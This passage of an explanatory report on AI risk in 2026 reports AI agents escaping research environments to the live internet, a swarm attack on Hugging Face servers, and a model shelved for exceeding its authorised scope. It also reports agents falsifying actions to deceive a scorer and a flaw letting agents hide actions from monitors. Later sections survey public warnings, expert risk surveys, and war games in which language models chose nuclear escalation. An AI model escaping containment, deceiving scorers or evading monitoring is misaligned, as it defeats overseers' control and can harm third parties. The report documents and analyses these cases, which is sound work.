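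OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents reached the live internet by using unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access when training restarted.

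OpenAI's lasting remedy was therefore to tighten limits on access while letting capability grow again. Agents could still get past limits that OpenAI had already strengthened after July, which supports half of Carlsmith's argument about the contractor and the bank account. But OpenAI found the gaps by using its own agents as testers, which supports his other point, that capable AI can help with the defence. How long the new limits last will depend on whether the testers stay ahead of the models OpenAI is now training.

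OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision kept customers from giving the model their own access and authority. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Rules that apply only at release would not address that danger.

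By mid-November, there were reports that a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been delayed. According to Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI had not confirmed any connection between the delays and the incidents.

### A selective record

Nobody yet knows how often agents exceed their permissions. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had admitted to more than 80 losses of control but made only 27 public. The court has not tested these claims, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that every major developer faces such risks.

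These numbers measure different things, and none comes with the total number of runs needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI has also published far more about its agents than most companies have, so a longer list of incidents may partly reflect a more thorough search. According to The Decoder, METR has asked all AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

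Most of the well-documented cases come from tests or training, often with the usual safeguards switched off, so, like the blackmail experiments, they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Public reports can also blame AI for events it did not cause. When technical failures hit Microsoft, a US aviation agency and a large bank in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

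Even a careful investigation depends on what the developer shares and whether the records are accurate. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. About 7% of the transcripts they studied contained actions that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments in deceiving the scorer. In November, OpenAI announced wider access for METR, Transluce and two other groups, but it kept the right to withhold material.

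In October, METR and Redwood also disclosed a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

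## What technologists warn of in public, and what expert surveys find

Long before any AI agent broke out of a test environment, prominent scientists and technology executives were warning that AI could end humanity. Most of their statements also include a request, which suggests what the signatories see as the source of the danger. Someone who wants governments to stop companies from building more capable models probably doubts that withholding authority from those models would be enough.

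### Statements from 2014 to 2025

In December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His reasoning was close to I. J. Good's, and he added that people, who evolve slowly, could not compete with a machine that kept redesigning itself. Two months earlier, the entrepreneur Elon Musk had called AI probably our biggest existential threat and suggested that governments regulate it. Neither man linked the danger to a particular job given to a machine.

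Hawking had been more precise in May of that year, in a newspaper article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. They treated autonomous weapons as a short-term issue.

In January 2015, Hawking and Musk joined dozens of AI researchers in signing an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose scientific advisory board included both men. The signatories asked only for research. An attached document divided this research into four problems: whether engineers had built a system correctly, whether they had built the right system, whether it was secure, and whether they could still fix it if they had got it wrong. The document also covered questions about weapons, such as whether to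 ban lethal autonomous weapons and who should be responsible for their mistakes.

Hawking and Musk also signed a second letter, in July 2015. Its signatories, many of them AI and robotics researchers, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They feared an arms race that would make such weapons cheap and common, until terrorists and dictators could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. They didn't argue that the weapons would be especially clever or would turn on their makers.

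The institute's best-known letter, from March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on training. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. The list of names was unreliable at first, and ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reports that some supposed signatories denied signing.

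Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes it in full. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. They could all agree to it partly because it doesn't specify a cause or a remedy.

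The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is far more specific. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Governments would lift the ban only after broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and only with strong public support. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, five Nobel laureates signed. (Transformer discloses that the institute is a donor to its publisher.)

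### Requests from inside the industry in 2026

On 28 July 2026, twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

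The Decoder points out that the signatories want a way to slow AI development but are not asking for it to be slowed now. OpenAI's response was similarly conditional. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, in The Business Times, quotes the company as believing that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, went much further in a personal comment, comparing AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writing that nobody is willing to stop alone.

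In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He predicted that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

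He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law gets in the way. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking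 over its own improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk also agreed, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit what customers can do with a model but leave its developer free to build and run it, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

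In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen such restrictions.

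### Different remedies for extinction and for weapons

| Statement | Where the signatories place the danger | What they ask for | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and Musk, 2014 | Capability, especially self-improvement | Regulation (Musk) | Hawking's joint article treats them as a short-term issue |
| Letter on AI research, January 2015 | Systems that don't do what people want | Research | In the attached document |
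| Letter on autonomous weapons, July 2015 | Authority to kill, and human misuse | A ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control | The whole subject |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Capability | Six months without training stronger models | No |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Unspecified | Priority | Only nuclear war, as a comparison |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Capability | A conditional ban on development | No, though the preamble mentions national security |
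| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Authority, and human misuse | Limits on military use | Autonomous weapons |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Speed of capability growth | Tools for slowing it | No |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Capability with misalignment, and human misuse | A slower pace and outside evaluators | Bioterrorism and cyberattacks |

The statements that warn of extinction or loss of control and call for a specific limit all seek to limit capability, while both letters about weapons seek to limit what people let machines do. This pattern is real, but it rests on six statements, and the Future of Life Institute organised three of them.

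Some technologists have warned about both intelligent machines and autonomous weapons. Within a few months, Hawking and Musk warned that clever machines could end humanity and signed the letter against autonomous weapons. Amodei also considers fully autonomous drone armies in a separate essay from June 2026, according to The Decoder. The remedies may simply reflect the means available, since governments have banned whole classes of weapon before and a company can stop a training run whenever it wants.

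Still, the signatories asked for limits on development, when they could have asked companies to keep powerful models away from critical infrastructure or to require human approval of important actions. This suggests that they don't expect limits on use to restrain a sufficiently capable system, which is Carlsmith's worry about the contractor and the bank account. The weapons letters don't depend on that worry, because they describe harm that people would cause on purpose or permit, and they don't predict extinction.

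*Pacing the Frontier* blurs the distinction, because automating AI research means handing research decisions to AI systems. A company that required a person to choose and approve each experiment would limit its AI systems' authority, and its models would improve more slowly as a result. That rule might satisfy people who disagree about where the danger comes from.

### The charge of distraction

The day after the pause letter became widely known, many AI ethicists objected that it drew attention to the wrong things. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, replied that AI's harms already exist and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They named exploited workers, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power. Their criticism also concerned authority, because they thought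 that talk of powerful "digital minds" hid the people who decide where to use the software.

In three experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose which risks to address.

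Warnings about nearer harms have continued. In the same month as *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates called in a statement for governments to prepare for AI's economic effects (CMS, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a different complaint in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She compares AI systems to mirrors that reflect patterns in the records of past human behaviour and have no understanding of their own. In her view, people endanger themselves by trusting these reflections to judge for them, and by losing confidence and practice in judging for themselves. She argues that talk of "superhuman" machines makes this worse, because it treats human judgment as a slower version of what the machine does.

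Vallor shares Dennett's worry about machines with more authority than competence, and adds that alarm about superintelligence may encourage the deference she fears. This second claim is plausible but hard to test. Her argument applies well to a minister who follows a chatbot's advice, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because nobody there deferred to the agents' judgment and the agents did not need understanding in Vallor's sense to get into the servers.

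### The charge of self-interest

Other critics ask who gains from the warnings. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the AI race, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and to entrusting Amodei with so much power. Quartz had earlier read Amodei's January 2026 essay about AI's dangers as partly a positioning statement.

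Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and he wants governments to require other companies to do what Anthropic has promised to do voluntarily. Anthropic also makes a concession by letting in evaluators who can report its incidents.

He would give up less under his broader proposal. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is probably why rivals could support it, but it also means he isn't arguing against his own interest. He has also backed restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. These restrictions would protect American companies' lead while they slowed down.

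The warning could be true even if the company profits from it. Some critics think Amodei asks for too little, and from outside, a timid compromise would look much like a marketing ploy. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can make the risks very small.

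### Two governments that refused

Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

Trump's remark is about rivalry and doesn't address how dangerous AI is. Winning AI is worth nothing if the winner loses control of its systems. But he is right that any slowdown by one country has a real weakness, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had already conceded this. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, which is why they asked for an international effort.

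The choice has the same structure as the earlier game about delegating to AI. Each government does better by racing if the other slows down, and may also prefer to race if the other races. They could agree to slow down if both came to believe that the race was dangerous enough to themselves, or if each could check on the other. Amodei's evaluators are an attempt to provide such checks, at least between companies. Whether leaders come to see the race as that dangerous depends partly on how much they believe the warnings.

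### How far a warning should change anyone's mind

A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that people would be more likely to give it if the danger were real. In terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning, if the danger is real) / P(warning, if it is not)

An executive's motives affect how much evidence a warning provides, though they don't settle whether the danger is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance of a serious danger at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The executive would issue a warning with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 30% if it were not, since warnings also attract investors and favourable rules. Hearing the warning therefore doubles the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. If the executive would have given the warning either way, the listener learns nothing from it about the danger.

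A warning carries more weight when the speaker has changed position, because people who were already alarmed would have given it anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of faster AI development. After the Hugging Face attack, he said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the world might have to pace development. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as OpenAI's pause in September, are better evidence still, although the company also had its reputation to consider.

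The number of signatures on a warning should carry much less weight than it usually does. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the listener's probability from 5% to 98%. But employees of the same few companies read the same research, talk to each other and see the same internal results, so the tenth signature adds very little evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatories in one version of its website, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days after publication. Neither source reports how many colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

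Broad wording also makes it easier to collect support but harder to tell why people signed. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't mention extinction, and The Decoder observes that its signatories disagree. Someone could sign because they expect machines to take over, or because they think governments should have more time to protect jobs.

An argument for existential catastrophe requires several steps, and expertise in AI helps in assessing some more than others. The chief scientist of an AI company knows better than almost anyone what the next model can do, and may know whether it follows instructions, but has no special knowledge of whether armies would give it weapons or whether a damaged civilisation would recover.

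### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of the problems with open letters because researchers choose whom to ask and can report the views of people who think the risk is small. The largest survey on extinction comes from the research group AI Impacts. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Respondents were randomly assigned different versions of the question about extinction.

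| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | 10% |

Respondents gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI by any route, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording had a much larger effect on the same survey's estimates of timing. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance that machines could automate every occupation only by 2116, although occupations are made of tasks.

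These medians show that catastrophe from AI is not a fringe concern among the people who build it, but they can't support a calculation that depends on whether the risk is 5% or 10%. Researchers who worry about AI risk may also have been more willing to respond, although the invitation did not present the survey as being about extinction.

Forecasting experience seems to lower estimates of the risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median probability of about 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, so nobody knows whether their skill extends to an event without precedent.

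### The Delphi study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe 24 risks from AI would be by late 2030. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise. The survey ran over three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

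They considered two futures, one in which organisations and governments take no further measures specific to AI and one in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome.

| Risk | No further measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
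| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

When the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice, chosen by 26.8%. Centralisation of power came second, with 23.5%.

Risks that resemble a gradual surrender of authority ranked lower. Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common concerns, and its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe was between 5% and 10% if pragmatic measures were taken. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth among the experts' concerns. The five-year horizon may partly explain this, because the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could take decades. An expert could agree with them completely and still give it a low rating for 2030.

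The categories also partly mix capability with authority. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that AI systems develop, gain access to or are given by people, and the harm may come from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a tool, and includes lethal autonomous weapons. A high rating for "dangerous capabilities" is therefore weak evidence that capability matters most.

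The Delphi study counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to institutions, which is a threshold far short of existential. The botnet in Amodei's warning would qualify even if it killed no one. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the Delphi study estimates the probability of a huge disaster but does not address whether people would recover from it.

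Its findings on responsibility are clearer. For nearly every risk, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Experts in an earlier survey had similar expectations. According to *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% of the 51 surveyed agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, a higher level of agreement than any of these surveys found on the likelihood of a catastrophe.

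### What the public wants

With its October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted online between 29 September and 5 October. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

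Transformer splits this figure into 30% who said never and 34% who would accept it once it was safe. Only the first group rejects the technology. Another 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, which leaves 31% who chose none of these answers. An organisation campaigning for a ban chose the questions and described the key terms to respondents before asking for their views.

Public opinion seems less settled in other polls. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in the same month and found mixed opinions about AI's risks and benefits. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race, while 74% were concerned about the power it might give technology companies.

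Opposition to autonomous weapons is broader than worry about extinction. Ipsos polled nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries around the end of 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and 61% opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, while 21% supported them. The campaign had an interest in the result. Opposition also depends on context. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became considerably more favourable when he told them such weapons would protect their own troops.

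In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of 1,397 US adults opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Among the youngest adults, 69% opposed it. "Selecting targets" could describe a weapon that fires by itself or a program that gives an officer a list, so the results don't show how little human control people would accept.

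Another question in the same poll separates competence from authority more clearly than any of the open letters do. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both. Most people would keep a person involved even where the machine is better. It is less clear how they would use that involvement, given how rarely Claude Code users refuse a request.

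## War games with language models and experiments with human operators

To find out what language models would do in command of an army, researchers let them run fictional countries in war games, with full authority over the armed forces and sometimes over nuclear weapons. In practice, a machine is more likely to give advice that a person can reject, and other experiments have tested how people handle such advice.

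### How the games work

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a game with eight fictional countries, each played by a separate copy of the same model. The prompt describes each country's history and goals, some of which conflict. A game lasts 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, every copy writes private reasoning, then chooses up to three actions from a menu of 27 that runs from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and it can also send messages. Another model summarises the consequences, and all eight countries see the summary before they choose again.

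After the game, the researchers score how far each country escalated. They sort the actions into six categories of severity, numbered *x* = 1 to 6, and give each action this score:

score = 2^*x* − 4

Each action gets a score that is not shown to the models: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for an ordinary action, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for a violent attack and 60 for a nuclear strike. A country's scores for each day are added together, so one that partly disarms and also bombs its neighbour gets 26.

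Rivera and colleagues tested five models, all of them now long out of date, in ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. These are the averages for the neutral games:

| Model | Escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear strikes | Nuclear strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
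| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 |

The percentages are shares of all actions, which makes nuclear strikes look rarer than they were. Countries took hundreds of actions in each game, so 0.21% meant an average of more than one nuclear strike per game.

The escalation score can also mislead. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, although GPT-4 never used force and Llama-2-Chat sometimes launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and the score adds up the points for each action, so fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike.

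GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack by writing that many countries have nuclear weapons, then added, "We have it! Let's use it." Both models came from the same initial training, but GPT-4-Base launched about 20 nuclear strikes per game and GPT-4 launched none. This suggests that the later training affected their behavior far more than any difference in capability did, although the comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base could read less text and so did not see the list of past actions.

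*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. Rivera and colleagues had no human players for such a comparison. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the differences varied with the model. The models also failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences of the individual players they were meant to imitate.

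### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 steps that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw a description of each step but not the value, up to 1,000, that Payne recorded for it. A country won outright if it gained five points of territory.

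Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total and reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games (20 of 21). But this figure counts every action with a value of 450 or more, and two of the actions above 450 are threats. One targets major cities and demands surrender, and the other is a final warning before an all-out strike. Payne mentions three occasions when such a threat lacked its full effect because neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. The share of games in which a player fired one may therefore be somewhat below 95%.

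Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

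The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents. Under this rule, the game has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one that is one to three steps higher. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning, which launches no weapons, and the rule replaced it with an attack on the enemy's cities.

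The figure is much lower when counted by move instead of by game. The models chose an action of 450 or more 28 times before the final turn and at most 42 more times on final turns, which is between 4% and 11% of all moves. The count by game is more relevant to danger because a single nuclear strike can be a disaster, but it does not mean that the models fired nuclear weapons on most turns.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. It also lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure. This is good advice, although Payne can't fully separate the effect of the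 deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines were also the ones about a coming first strike, the overthrow of the government, a race for minerals and a military standoff.

### What the games reward

Nobody suffers if a model loses one of these games, and the rules and prompts encourage escalation. In Payne's game, whichever side takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and territory decides who wins. Mutual destruction happens only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. A side that chooses it alone can win, whereas a real leader would have to expect retaliation.

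These rules affect how to interpret one of Payne's most striking results, that no model ever chose any of the eight steps involving a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for models to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding loses the game. An experiment that rewarded a compromise acceptable to both sides would help distinguish these explanations.

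The prompt for the first-strike scenario states that the side that strikes first will probably survive, that hesitation means annihilation, and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". Gemini's only deliberate all-out attack came in this scenario. A model that attacks after reading this prompt may be following its instructions, so the attack is weak evidence that it would recommend one in a real crisis, where intelligence is uncertain and advisers disagree.

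Payne defends the historical framing by arguing that models need a recognisable situation to draw on what they have learned. He also points out that the three models behaved very differently with identical prompts, and kept their distinctive styles whichever country they played. This shows that the prompts did not determine everything, but the prompts may still have made all three models more aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

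Rivera and colleagues defend their games differently, arguing that real users would also give a model goals and historical background, so the games may still be informative about such uses. They tested several changes to their prompts, but call the study a proof of concept and admit that specific instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

Small choices of method can greatly affect the results. Lamparth and colleagues found that the models' aggressiveness depended on whether they wrote out a discussion among the players or directly stated what the team would do. Payne leaves this out when summarizing the study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than experts.

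*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of wording with a game in which the first nine rounds are always the same and the model decides only the tenth. The researchers vary only the language of the prompt. Several models refuse to answer when the researchers ask them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A refusal in conversation is therefore a poor substitute for testing what a model chooses from a menu during a crisis.

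Comparing the games also can't show whether models have become more dangerous as they have become more capable. Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in Rivera's game, while Claude Sonnet 4 often reached the nuclear level in Payne's. But Payne designed his game as a nuclear crisis, and Rivera's gave eight countries a menu with many peaceful actions. Researchers would have to run old and new models through the same game to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the game's design.

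No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and several nuclear powers have pledged to keep the decision with people. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to give that decision to a model. He is more concerned about models that help select targets, assess escalation or draft messages during a crisis. Whether a model's aggressive choices would matter in those roles depends on the people who receive its advice.

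### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject a machine that is more reliable than they are.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to military advice. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as tail shape. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong, and the researchers described its source as either extensively tested or still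 in testing.

People with a moderate background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI most. They changed their answers 25% of the time after the AI made a recommendation, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this peak to the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject.

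This is evidence that a small amount of AI knowledge may increase reliance. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The downward part of the curve is also based on fewer people. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

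Members of the public do not usually identify aircraft as part of their work, so *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. This time it separated good advice from bad and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture.

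| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful for judging human review. It suggests that cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and comparable members of the public between one time in six and one time in five.

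Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence of algorithm aversion, but it probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it were not rejecting advice.

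Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' better performance, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took part three years after the public did, and ChatGPT was released in between. They also had higher practice scores. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. None of those factors clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice, so this smaller study gives little support to the idea that general knowledge of AI protects people.

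Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was no guide to whether the advice was correct, although relying on such descriptions is sensible when they are accurate. A similar description could have the same effect on officers using a real system that works well in tests but badly in a new war.

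### When the person approves and the machine decides

Rivera and colleagues warn that people might come to carry out a model's proposals with minimal thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. Its formal authority would still be only that of an adviser. How far this happens depends on how often reviewers accept bad advice:

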